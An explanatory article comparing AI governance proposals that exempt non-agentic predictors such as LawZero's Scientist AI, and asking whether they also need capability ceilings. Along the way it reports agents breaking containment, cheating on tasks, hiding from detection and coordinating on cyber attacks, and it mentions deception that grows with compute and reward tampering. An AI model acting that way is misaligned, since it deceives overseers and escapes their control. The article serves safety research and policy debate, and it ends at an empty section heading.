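# Should an exemption for non-agentic AI also cap how capable the exempted systems may be?

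## What a non-agentic exemption is, and what a capability ceiling would add

Under a non-agentic exemption, the limits that a law or treaty places on AI agents do not apply to AI systems that only answer questions. An *agent* here is an AI system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals and has some means of affecting the world. A *non-agentic predictor*, or predictor for short, only returns probabilities or answers to queries, and nobody has trained it to bring about outcomes. Supporters of such an exemption hope to restrict the systems most likely to escape human control while keeping much of AI's benefits to science and medicine.

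A *capability ceiling* is an upper limit on how capable a permitted system may be. Regulators could set it directly, by testing what a system can do, or use a proxy such as training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). An exemption without a ceiling would allow a predictor that outperformed every human scientist, as long as it remained a predictor. Adding a ceiling would make predictors illegal above some level of capability, even if they still only answered questions.

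Much of the interest in restricting agents comes from recent events. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio described incidents from the preceding months in which agents broke out of containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated on aims nobody had given them, including cyber attacks.

### The same knowledge in a predictor and in an agent

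Suppose somebody builds a "science predictor," a system that takes a statement from any field of science and returns the probability that it is true. Its probabilities are calibrated, so about 70% of the statements it rates at 70% turn out to be true. A chemist enters the claim that a certain compound blocks an enzyme at a dose patients can tolerate, and the system returns 20%. It doesn't then order the compound or try alternatives. To find out about another compound, the chemist has to ask.

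Nobody has built a system that general, but LawZero is working on something close to it, called Scientist AI. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio launched the organisation in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an everyday example in which the system receives the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and returns a probability of 0.05.

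The chemist's employer could also put the same knowledge into an agent, set it the goal of finding a drug for the disease, and give it a budget, an internet connection and a robotic laboratory. The agent would then draw up a plan, buy compounds, run the tests, drop what fails and revise the plan, possibly for weeks and without anyone approving the steps. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) say the difference is who chooses the means. The user of an agent still sets the goal, but the system works out how to reach it, so it may do things the user neither wanted nor expected.

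The chemistry could be identical in both cases, but with the science predictor a person has to decide what to do about the 0.2. That safeguard is weaker in practice because people who work with such advice may come to approve all of it, a danger Reed and colleagues also point out.

### The three pillars of agency

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the paper that introduced Scientist AI, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) break agency down into three properties, or "pillars," each of which comes in degrees.

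A system's *affordances* are the things it can do to the world. A weighing scale can only display a weight, whereas a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is fully conscious but paralysed, has no affordances, however intelligent they are.

*Goal-directedness* is the tendency to prefer one state of the world to another, all else being equal. A chess program has it because it favours winning over losing. A program that sorts images into two classes lacks it if its engineers train it only to give accurate probabilities. If they instead give one class double weight, they add a preference that did not come from the data.

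*Intelligence* is the ability to acquire knowledge and use it, which takes in learning, memory and reasoning.

Bengio and colleagues hold that an AI system needs all three pillars to pose the dangers they fear from agents, and that removing any one would address most of the ways humans could lose control. In *The Scientist AI* (2026), a newer account from LawZero, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues say more cautiously that removing a pillar substantially reduces the risk. Some risk could remain under either account, which is partly why the designers restrict both affordances and goal-directedness, so that one restriction still holds if the other fails.

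Proponents of non-agentic AI want it to be as intelligent as possible, which is why the question of a ceiling arises. Of the three pillars, the science predictor's affordances amount to a number on a screen, and it has no preference about what the chemist does next. But the definition of a predictor sets no limit on the third pillar, intelligence. The system might know as much pharmacology as a good graduate student or more than the whole profession combined, and an inspector who checked only for agency would pass it in either case.

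Bengio and colleagues, who designed Scientist AI, accept a cap on capability as a safety measure for agents. A system that only drives a car, or only operates a drug-discovery robot, is an agent within its domain, and they allow that people might run such narrow agents safely if the limits on their capabilities make loss of control unlikely enough. They see no need for a cap on systems that have almost no goals or affordances.

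Under these pillars, a language model that has only learned the statistics of human text is not goal-directed. But developers normally train today's chatbots further with human feedback, rewarding the answers that people like, which gives them a goal. A chatbot without tools has few affordances, but it is still not a predictor in the sense used here, because its developers trained it to bring about an outcome, a satisfied user.

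### How Scientist AI is meant to work

The design in the 2025 paper has two parts. A *world model* looks at data and generates theories of cause and effect that might explain it, giving more weight to a theory the better it fits and the simpler it is. An *inference machine* then takes a question X and a candidate answer Y, and estimates how probable Y is by averaging over the theories:

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D)

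Here D is the data, T is a theory, and the sum runs over all the theories. Suppose two theories of a disease remain, theory A with a weight of 0.7 and theory B with a weight of 0.3. The chemist's drug works with probability 0.9 if A is right and 0.2 if B is right. Its overall probability of working is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.69. A system that used only theory A would return 0.9, which leaves out the uncertainty about which theory is right. The real sum has too many terms to compute, so neural networks must approximate it. The inference machine keeps no memory between queries, so it lacks the lasting internal state that a standing goal would need.

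Fornasiere and colleagues have since reorganized the design into a *generator*, which proposes hypotheses and arguments, and an *estimator*, which assigns the probabilities. Only the estimator has to be neutral, because it checks the generator's output. LawZero also has a formal result that bounds the chance of training a dangerous predictor by accident, but the system is still under construction.

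Bengio and colleagues foresee three uses for the non-agentic AI they propose. It could suggest experiments likely to distinguish between rival scientific theories. People would carry out the experiments and feed the results back in as data. It could also serve as a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. Finally, it could help researchers find out whether and how anyone can build a superintelligent agent safely.

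A ceiling on predictors would also cap those used as guardrails for agents. Bengio and colleagues require a guardrail to be at least as capable as the system it guards, since a more capable agent might find a way around it. The cap would matter little if the regime kept every agent below the same level, but a good deal if some agents, legal or illegal, exceeded it.

### What a regime would forbid, and what an exemption would let through

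A regime that restricts agents might bar developers from training general systems to pursue goals in the world, or from connecting a capable model to tools and letting it run without a person's approval. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025), for example, proposes that regulators measure how agentic a system is and set a maximum, much as they do for vehicle emissions, with a hard stop on any development beyond it. The science predictor would stay within this limit on agency however capable it was, so limiting its capability would require a separate ceiling.

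Which systems an exemption covers depends on which parts of a system are tested for agency. Osmond and Jego (2026) argue in *Mind The Gap* that agency lies in the software around a model, specifically the loop that feeds results back to it and the permissions to use tools. On their account, a huge language model that only generates text has no agency, while a small, old one running in a loop with write access to a database has plenty. An exemption based on this view would cover any chatbot whose owner had disconnected its tools. The pillars suggest a stricter test that also covers training. Fewer existing systems would pass that test, though the science predictor passes both.

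Agency and capability vary separately, so a regime has four kinds of system to deal with.

| | No capability ceiling | Capability ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | General agents that plan and act across most tasks: the main target of the restrictions | Narrow agents, such as a self-driving car or a drug-discovery robot: a regime might tolerate them |
| Predictor | The science predictor at any level of skill, including far beyond human experts | The science predictor up to a set level, or a tool for one field, such as a protein-folding model |

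Few people want to ban the protein-folding model, and a regime that exempted the general agents would hardly count as restricting agents. The disagreement is over general systems that are not agents, in the lower left cell.

There are three arguments for leaving predictors uncapped. A system without goals has no motive to deceive or resist anyone, however much it knows. A ceiling would rule out systems that surpass human experts, which may bring the largest gains for science. Predictors used as guardrails also have to be capable enough to keep up with the agents they monitor.

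Others favour a ceiling. Ordinary software or some further training can turn a predictor into an agent that inherits what the predictor knew. People can also use a predictor's correct answers to do great harm. Rival states and the public may not trust a ban on dangerous agents if laboratories can lawfully own superhuman systems that are easily turned into them. Bengio and colleagues warn of conversion and misuse, and Fornasiere and colleagues expect that access to Scientist AI will need restriction and regulation. They propose guardrails, security and law, but not a limit on how capable the system may become.

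### Whether any law already draws this line

No law in force appears to restrict AI agents in general while exempting predictors, so the debate over the exemption is for now about proposals. The trade publication Forkast noted that no country had a comprehensive statute on AI agents in 2026. Osmond and Jego compared eleven regulatory and policy frameworks and found no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI. In the United States, few laws or rulings mention AI agents explicitly, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). A federal statute from 2000 defines an "electronic agent", but its purpose is to ensure that contracts signed by software can be valid.

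The European Union's AI Act is closer to the opposite arrangement. It does not define an agent, an omission that *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes as a deliberate way to avoid rewriting the law each time the technology changes. The Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with high-impact capabilities, which *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that in practice this broadly means training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP, and that the duties include adversarial testing and incident reporting. A science predictor trained above that line would probably owe the same duties as an agent of the same size. These duties do not set a ceiling, because a developer that meets them may go on to train a larger model.

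China has a voluntary convention specifically on AI agents. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) reports that twenty organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, released it in November 2026. One of its eight measures is to speed up the use of agents in manufacturing and commerce.

California has gone furthest towards separating advice from action, though only for decisions to discipline or dismiss workers. Governor Newsom has signed the No Robo Bosses Act (Hale 2026, *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'*), which stops employers from relying solely on an automated system for these decisions. Employers who rely mainly on such a system must have a human corroborate its output (Tobey, Carr and Atleson 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). They may still take an AI system's advice,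 and the Act sets no limit on how good that advice may be.

A second California bill contained wording much closer to a non-agentic exemption. In June 2026 the draft of SB 1106 defined agentic AI and then excluded any system that can respond only to a user's direct prompts and has no access to a network or a command line. The science predictor fits that exclusion almost word for word. Beyond the definition, the bill told the state's emergency services office to consider agentic AI when making recommendations on risks to critical infrastructure, but it would not have restricted agents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 1106* (2026), judged the definition neither simple nor broad and proposed replacing it. The committee also relayed an objection from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, that a system had to show all three listed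 capabilities to count as agentic, so one that carried out tasks on its own and used outside services could escape the definition because it did not also reach outside its network independently.

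## How existing proposals draw the line: by agency, by capability or by both

Statutes leave the question open, so the detailed proposals come from researchers and campaign groups. They are easiest to compare when applied to three systems. A protein-structure predictor such as AlphaFold beats human experts at one task and does nothing else. The science predictor answers questions from any field and is assumed here to be better than every human scientist. A self-driving car is an agent, but its only task is driving.

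Under a rule based only on agency, both predictors would pass and the car would fail. If the rule were based only on general capability, the car and the protein predictor would pass, and the science predictor would fail. Most of the proposals restrict the car less than the science predictor, so they give more weight to general capability than to agency.

### An exemption with caps on top

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, comes closest to writing a non-agentic exemption. A physicist, he co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. He wants to "close the gates" to AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, at least until people know how to build it safely. He calls a system that lacks one of the three a tool, and he thinks people can manage tools, though it takes effort.

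Aguirre's "autonomy" largely overlaps with affordances and goal-directedness, two of Bengio's three pillars. Generality, which has no separate pillar, is the breadth of tasks a system can handle, including tasks it wasn't trained for. A system counts as strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at what it does best or, if it is a general system, across a broad range of tasks. Aguirre lists AlphaFold as intelligent but not general, and autonomous vehicles as autonomous but not general. The science predictor is both general and intelligent but appears to have no autonomy.

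How much regulation a system gets depends on how many strong properties it has. If it has only one, as AlphaFold does, the developer could train it without asking anybody, and any requirements at release would depend on its risks and uses. If it has two, the developer would have to register before training. Before release, the system would also need independent audits and an approved safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk of major harm stays below a set level. The science predictor and a self-driving car that drives as well as an expert are both in this group. If a system has all three properties, the developer would need approval before training and would have to provide guarantees, including a kill switch that nobody can remove.

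Aguirre would change liability law along the same lines. Whoever builds or runs a system with all three properties would be strictly liable, paying for the harm it does whether or not anyone proves fault. Developers could return to ordinary, fault-based liability by showing that their system is weak, narrow or "passive." Passive systems have very limited ability to act or carry out complex tasks without direct human involvement, even after modest modification.

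Aguirre's exemption has a ceiling, because he adds two hard caps that apply to tools as well as agents. One is 10²⁷ FLOP of total computation, more than anyone had used to train a model when he wrote in March 2025. The other limits a system's running speed to 10²⁰ FLOP per second, which he roughly equates to the output of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Anything above either cap would be illegal until an international agreement raised that cap.

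The cap on total computation is tighter than it looks, because Aguirre counts everything that went into an output: preparing the data, the original training, any fine-tuning and generating the answer. Suppose a laboratory spends 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP on training the science predictor and another 10²⁶ on fine-tuning it. That leaves 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for any one answer, which the fastest legal cluster would use up in about 35 days. The laboratory could not get around the cap by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, because the larger model's training counts towards the smaller one's total.

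Aguirre's exemption deliberately includes a ceiling on capability. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, the online version of his chapter on tools, welcomes general passive "oracles" but calls tools "probably manageable" only while they stay comparable to the most advanced systems of the time, March 2025. Developers have since gone well past those systems, so on a literal reading some of today's tools already exceed the level he considered probably manageable.

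However, Aguirre's compute cap doesn't quite match the capability limit he describes. He writes that hard limits could keep general capability at "approximately human level", but concedes that a compute cap is blunt and, unless it is quite low, unlikely to prevent dangerous general systems that fall short of runaway superintelligence. A laboratory might therefore manage to build a superhuman science predictor with less than 10²⁷ FLOP, which would be legal under the cap but more capable than Aguirre wants tools to be.

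Aguirre counts a system as strongly autonomous if it can perform many-step tasks without significant human oversight, or if people can easily make it do so. He suspects that almost any extremely general and capable system will meet this definition. To prevent that, he suggests training models with deliberately weak planning ability, or building oracles that avoid answering questions about what to do. If neither works, the science predictor moves into the tier for systems with all three properties, even though it has never taken an action. The exemption would then cover fewer predictors as they improved, well before they reached the cap.

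He would also regulate some systems more heavily because of the knowledge they contain. He thinks an expert virology AI should probably go into a higher tier, even if it is both narrow and passive.

### Limits on training, whatever the system is for

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would set the limit a thousand times lower. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. Under their draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

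Agency does matter to their reasoning. They think humanity would probably survive the catastrophes that people might cause with AI tools, including wars and biological attacks. They are most afraid of a system that stops being a passive tool and becomes capable enough to take power away from humans permanently. Even so, the draft's articles on training and research contain no exemption for passive tools.

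The draft defines superintelligence by capability, as any AI with cognitive abilities so far beyond human ones that it could plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity. The coalition would assume that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence, and the developer would have no chance to argue about agency. So even if LawZero's lawyers could argue that a system that only answers questions can't carry out anything, that would not help much.

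The limits themselves are amounts of training compute:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴. The limit is also a tenth of the level at which the EU begins to impose extra duties on a model.
- For models that already exist when the treaty takes effect, further training is illegal above 10²³ FLOP. By the middle of 2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above the main limit, many of them free to download. The coalition couldn't stop people from using those, but Scher and colleagues think it could prevent large modifications.
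- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers must submit their code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing. Sixteen H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would take around a week to reach 10²² FLOP.

Developers could do anything smaller without permission. Scher and colleagues describe all the numbers as best guesses. The head of the coalition's technical body could change them immediately for 30 days if delay posed a security risk.

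Even a predictor that isn't especially good could be illegal under these rules. With the algorithms of 2025, a science predictor trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would probably contain less knowledge than the best chatbots of that year. The draft also restricts training much more than use, so existing agents trained above the limit could keep running on monitored chips, while a new predictor of the same size would be banned.

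Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but they chose to limit compute because nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before training it. They think testing only the finished system would be too late, because once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones. Their point about timing applies to any ceiling that relies on tests of finished models, regardless of how closely compute tracks capability.

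The treaty also limits developers to an approved list of techniques for training runs above 10²² FLOP, and inspectors would treat a novel method as evidence of illegal research. This might be especially difficult for LawZero, whose researchers want to train AI in a new way and would first have to get their methods onto the list. The draft also restricts research that makes general-purpose systems much more capable, which could include a safer training method if it also produced a better predictor.

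Under Article IV, the technical body may authorize "carveouts" for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its head considers safe, although either the United States or China can veto them. With oversight, these projects could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP. The drafters also encourage research on drug discovery, materials and other specific applications, provided it doesn't advance general cognitive abilities.

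The self-driving car, though an agent, therefore has an explicit exception, and the protein predictor would fit easily under the ones for medicine or drug discovery. The science predictor has no comparable exception. LawZero could request one for it as a safety project, especially if the system were to serve as a guardrail, but both superpowers would have to agree to trust a general system of the kind the treaty is meant to prevent.

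Both this draft and Aguirre's scheme allow for higher limits later. Aguirre mentions provable safety guarantees as a reason to raise his caps. Scher and colleagues would want, among other things, a research field with years of success in solving alignment problems and a consensus that its methods work on superintelligence. A predictor might eventually be allowed on those grounds, but its designers would first have to prove it safe. Under a plain non-agentic exemption, they would only have to show that it is not an agent.

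### Bans on superintelligence as such

The campaign group ControlAI draws a similar line in *A Narrow Path*, its plan to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for at least 20 years. The group's founder, Andrea Miotti, defined superintelligence in the Future of Life Institute interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI* as AI that is smarter than humans across a general range of tasks. This definition does not require the AI to act on its own.

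ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), a submission to the White House, turns this into rules for an American regulator. Developers would need a licence to train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and to get one they would have to present plans for managing the model's risks and shutting it down. Some capabilities would be banned even in licensed models and in models below the threshold. The ban relevant here states that "AI must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks".

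That seems to rule out the science predictor, because a system that can estimate the probability of any statement in any science is general in the ordinary sense. Its designers could object that estimating probabilities is a single task. ControlAI's proposed ban on AI systems improving or developing other AI systems might also apply to it, since Bengio and colleagues hope that researchers will use Scientist AI to find out how to build safe superintelligent agents. Whether advice to a human engineer counts as "improving" an AI is unclear from the wording.

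ControlAI welcomes "tool" and "narrow" AI for purposes such as cancer research. A protein predictor would clearly qualify, and a self-driving car should too if its makers can show that it stays predictable and under control. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a policy brief with much the same rules, contrasts "specialized" AI with superintelligent AI. A general system that only answers questions has no category of its own.

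Miotti had earlier co-written a different proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), under which only one international institution could develop advanced AI. Everyone else would be subject to a moratorium but could still build narrow systems. The science predictor could therefore exist only inside the consortium. Because the capability limit applies to outsiders, the rest of the world might still get the predictor's answers if the member states chose to share them.

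The best-known demand for a ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, which the Future of Life Institute organized. According to Scher and colleagues, tens of thousands of people had signed it by late 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. It makes no exception for systems without goals, so the ban would cover a sufficiently general predictor. A predictor that surpassed every scientist might still fall outside the ban if it couldn't, say, negotiate or write a good novel.

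Bengio signed the call for a ban, although he wants non-agentic AI to be as intelligent as possible. The two positions are compatible if he expects his design to lead to the scientific agreement needed to lift the ban. Lifting it would also require public support, which a proof about a training method may do little to win.

In their own papers, Bengio and LawZero ask for less. They would tolerate narrow agents with limited capabilities, including the car, and they want to restrict access to Scientist AI but not cap its capability. Among the positions compared here, only theirs would let a country permit the science predictor however capable it is.

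The disagreement with MIRI and ControlAI is partly about whom to trust to classify systems. Bengio and colleagues think designers can build a system that lacks goals and then show that it does. Scher and colleagues start from the fact that nobody can say with certainty why a current AI made a particular choice. If regulators can't inspect a system well enough to confirm that it has no goals, a rule about goals is hard to enforce, and a rule based on counting arithmetic operations looks attractive. That argument gets weaker if LawZero's methods work, since they are supposed to let outsiders check that a system has no goals.

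### Rules in force and bills before the US Congress

Lawmakers have so far been much less ambitious. In the EU, extra duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, whether they are agents or predictors. Aguirre complains that the AI Act doesn't treat general or superhuman AI as an unacceptable risk, and that any restrictions it places on such systems cover their deployment in Europe but not their development. The Act also exempts military AI.

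California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) lists SB 53's main requirements as published safety frameworks, whistleblower protections and incident reports within 15 days. As in the EU, developers have the same duties whether a model above the threshold is an agent or a predictor, and there is no cap on capability.

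Three bills before the US Congress would go further. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Danger is a broader test than agency, so officials could presumably block a predictor because of the information it can provide. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of any advanced model.

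Another of the three bills, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, is the most relevant to the exemption. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Since a predictor takes no actions, this liability would fall more heavily on developers of agents, which could give developers a reason to prefer predictors without exempting predictors from anything. The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. A predictor could still reach any level eventually, but this is the closest any of the three comes to a capability ceiling. None of them appears to exempt non-agentic systems.

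The table shows how each proposal or law would treat the three test systems. "Allowed" means that the proposal or law in that row doesn't forbid the system, though other rules, such as those for road safety, may still apply.

| Proposal or law | Where the line falls | Protein-structure predictor | Superhuman science predictor | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Autonomy, generality and intelligence together, with caps of 10²⁷ FLOP and 10²⁰ FLOP per second | Allowed | Allowed below the caps, with registration, audits and a safety case; stricter rules if it is easy to make autonomous | Allowed, with audits and a safety case if it drives at expert level |
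| Scher and colleagues | Training compute: illegal above 10²⁴ FLOP, monitored above 10²² | Allowed; can seek a carve-out if large | Illegal above 10²⁴ FLOP unless it wins a carve-out | Allowed; named among the possible carve-outs |
| ControlAI | General intelligence above the human level, with licences above 10²⁵ FLOP | Allowed | Illegal | Allowed if predictable and controllable |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Who builds it: advanced AI in one institution only | Allowed | Allowed only inside the consortium | Allowed |
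| Statement on Superintelligence | Outperforming all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | Allowed | Illegal if general enough, until scientists and the public agree | Allowed |
| Bengio and LawZero | Agency, with limits on the capability of narrow agents | Allowed | Allowed at any capability, with restricted access | Allowed if loss of control is unlikely enough |
| EU AI Act and SB 53 | Training compute, as a trigger for duties | Allowed | Allowed, with duties if above the trigger | Allowed |

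## The argument that absence of agency is enough

Bengio and LawZero would allow a science predictor of any capability because they think that a system with no goals and almost no ways to act on the world is unlikely to escape human control, however intelligent it becomes. They also think they know how to build one. If they are right, a cap on capability would do little to prevent loss of control. It might increase the risk, since Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that a predictor becomes safer as its developers give it more computing power.

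### Why more computing power might make a predictor safer

The designers of a chess program choose its goal, and could have trained it to lose. The designers of a predictor have no comparable choice, because its starting assumptions and data together determine one correct probability for each question. If the correct answer to the chemist's question is 20%, a system with the goal of getting the drug to market would have to give a wrong answer to advance that goal, and its training penalizes wrong answers.

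The conditional probability of Y given X is the probability of both together divided by the probability of X. When a question assumes something impossible, both numbers are zero and any answer fits the definition, so a hidden preference could decide what the system returns. Bengio and colleagues would have a guardrail reject such questions, along with some whose premises are very improbable.

Bengio and colleagues argue for giving predictors more computing power by contrasting them with agents. More computing power makes an agent better at finding ways to score well that its designers never intended. Some of these, such as seizing control of the mechanism that hands out its rewards, may only be open to a very capable system. In experiments they cite, language models became more prone to deception as developers trained them with more computing power. A predictor's training, by contrast, has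 a single best solution, the correct probabilities, and more computing power brings the network closer to it.

Compute can also partly replace data. The rules of Go fit on a page, but playing well takes a large neural network, which can learn from games that the computer generates from those rules. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues want the world model to generate practice questions for the inference machine. More data would still help settle which theory is right.

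The guarantee holds only as compute approaches infinity. A real network may miss a good theory, and Bengio and colleagues compare the search to looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. "Safer" here means only that the system's answers come closer to what an honest reasoner would conclude from the same data.

### From honest training to a bound on danger

Bengio told the 80,000 Hours podcast that if developers can build honesty into an AI, they get safety. In July 2026, LawZero released *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, which turns this idea into a mathematical argument.

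Most text consists of people saying things, and a model that learns to continue such text may also pick up the writers' aims. LawZero would therefore label each record in the training data as either a fact or a claim. Only direct measurements, proven statements and the outputs of executed programs count as facts. When the Flat Earth Society's website states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, the dataset records that the society said so in 2025. Whether the Earth is accelerating upwards is a separate hypothesis, and the predictor has to estimate its probability. During training, the system must consider the truth of a claim as one possible explanation for why somebody made it. Training therefore requires the system to explain a person's threat or boast rather than imitate it.

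The next ingredient is the training objective. Developers start with a prior, which gives every possible theory a weight before any data come in. Updating those weights on the data produces the *Bayesian posterior*, the probabilities an ideal reasoner would end up with. If P is this posterior and Q is the predictor, the objective J gives Q a penalty:

J(Q) = 0 if Q matches P on every question, and J(Q) > 0 otherwise

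J doesn't depend on anyone's approval, so flattering the user doesn't improve the score. In the paper, "honest" means that no aim influences the answers, so P can be honest and still be mistaken if the data are poor.

Training must also be *consequence-invariant*, which means developers never reward or select a predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. For example, they couldn't release two versions and keep the one whose forecasts came true more often, because that version might have succeeded by making the world easier to predict. They may record what happened after a release and add it to the data for a later training run. The predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, as long as those effects don't affect its score.

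Bengio and colleagues illustrate the formal version with a point that moves left or right at random along a line, while published forecasts nudge it. To steer the point to five steps right of its start, a predictor would have to push right whenever the point is short of the target and left whenever it has gone too far. In a mirror image of this world, the same behaviour would drive the point to five steps left of its start. A consequence-invariant predictor has to treat the two worlds alike, so it can't steer towards either target. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this symmetry doesn't rule out steering towards the starting point, which is the same in both worlds.

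The paper proves that the ideal posterior P has this symmetry. A half-trained network almost certainly lacks it, so the paper instead requires the training process to have it, and considers how likely that process is to produce something dangerous along the way.

To define "dangerous", designers name a harm, such as the system escaping human oversight. A guardrail withholds any answer that, by the predictor's own estimate, would raise the odds of that harm by more than a set amount. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind this guardrail would still raise the odds of the harm above a limit, according to P. Such a predictor would typically have to underestimate the harm repeatedly and in a coordinated way for its answers to pass the guardrail.

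Now sort all possible predictors into bands according to their penalty J, so that each band contains predictors that are about equally far from P. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training begins. Let C be the most by which training can multiply that share within a band. The theorem is then:

Probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If one predictor in a trillion is dangerous in the worst band, and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the probability of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a billion. This bound holds at every step of training. The proof is a few lines of algebra, so the safety of a real system depends on whether the initial fraction of dangerous predictors and the factor by which training increases it are in fact small.

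### Which of the assumptions are untested

The argument for a small R is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine the predictor as the guardrail of a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 healthy users over 100 critical conversation turns each. The guardrail has to misjudge all 10,000 turns for this to happen. If 1% of the predictors in a band would make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

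The paper gives this number only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But independence matters a great deal, because a predictor with one mistaken belief about how people become dependent on a chatbot might misjudge all 10,000 turns for the same reason, and such a belief needn't be rare. An appendix to the paper covers a similar possibility, that dangerous predictors could be far more common if the errors that lead to harm barely affect the penalty. Nobody has yet shown that R is small for a specific harm.

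They argue that C should be small because nothing in the training pushes towards the dangerous predictors. Training could still favour them by accident if they shared some feature that it rewards. Researchers can't compute C or R directly. They could disprove a claim that R is small by searching a band and finding many dangerous predictors, but finding none wouldn't prove the claim.

The theorem assumes that claims and facts are labelled adequately. LawZero has set out what the labelling must achieve but has not published a finished method. The theorem also assumes that the predictor understands factual statements as people intend them, even in fields where nearly all the data are claims. Suggested tests for this include checking whether the predictor gives the same answer to paraphrases of a question. Finally, the ideal posterior must itself be safe behind the guardrail over the whole period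 of use, because many answers that each add an acceptable risk could add up to an unacceptable total.

Bengio and colleagues concede that consequence-invariant training is hard to certify from a system's answers alone. Regulators would need access to the training code and data, and would have to trust that the developer had used them. A law that exempted predictors based on this argument would in effect exempt a training method.

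A simpler result doesn't involve C or R, so it doesn't depend on C being small. As compute grows without limit, the predictor approaches P, and the guarded system becomes as safe as one built on P. This is the formal counterpart of the 2025 claim about computing power. It still requires that the predictor converges and that P is safe enough behind the guardrail.

The theorem for real, finite systems, however, gives one bound for all bands, and that bound doesn't shrink as predictors improve. The theorem also covers only harms that require many errors or very large ones. The number of errors needed for a catastrophe may well fall as capability rises, because people will use a better predictor for bigger decisions. A laboratory might check a mediocre system's advice about a new pathogen several times, but act on a single answer from a system that has been right for years.

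### Forecasts that make themselves true

Even a predictor without goals can influence the world through its answers. Suppose that a widely trusted system estimates the chance that a certain bank will fail this month. If it publishes 2%, depositors stay calm and the chance really is 2%. If it publishes 90%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance really is 90%. Both forecasts are accurate, so a system trained only for accuracy has no reason to prefer the harmless one. In the notation of the 2026 paper, a published forecast q is consistent when

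q = Q(the bank fails, given that the system publishes q)

and here the equation has two solutions.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed asking a *counterfactual* question, which is about a situation that differs from the real one. The user asks how likely the bank is to fail if somebody deletes the answer before anyone reads it. The system returns 2%, and it can't gain anything by frightening depositors because they never see the forecast in the imagined situation. But the answer describes a world without the forecast, so it may be wrong in a world where people read it. The question may also have an impossible premise if the imagined situation contradicts what the system has learned, which again leaves the answer undetermined. Bengio and colleagues also suggest that a second copy of the system could check whether releasing the first one's answer would cause harm.

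In the 2026 paper, the predictor instead learns to estimate what would happen if the system published a given number. The ordinary software around it, called *scaffolding*, then chooses among the consistent forecasts using a written rule that outsiders can audit, such as preferring the one least likely to lead to harm. The choice is therefore no longer hidden inside the neural network. Somebody still has to write the rule, and for an election forecast that means making a political decision about which outcome the software should favour.

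This problem probably grows with capability. Few people change their plans because of a poor forecaster's predictions, but a superhuman one could move markets every time it answered a question about them.

### Goals hidden inside a predictor

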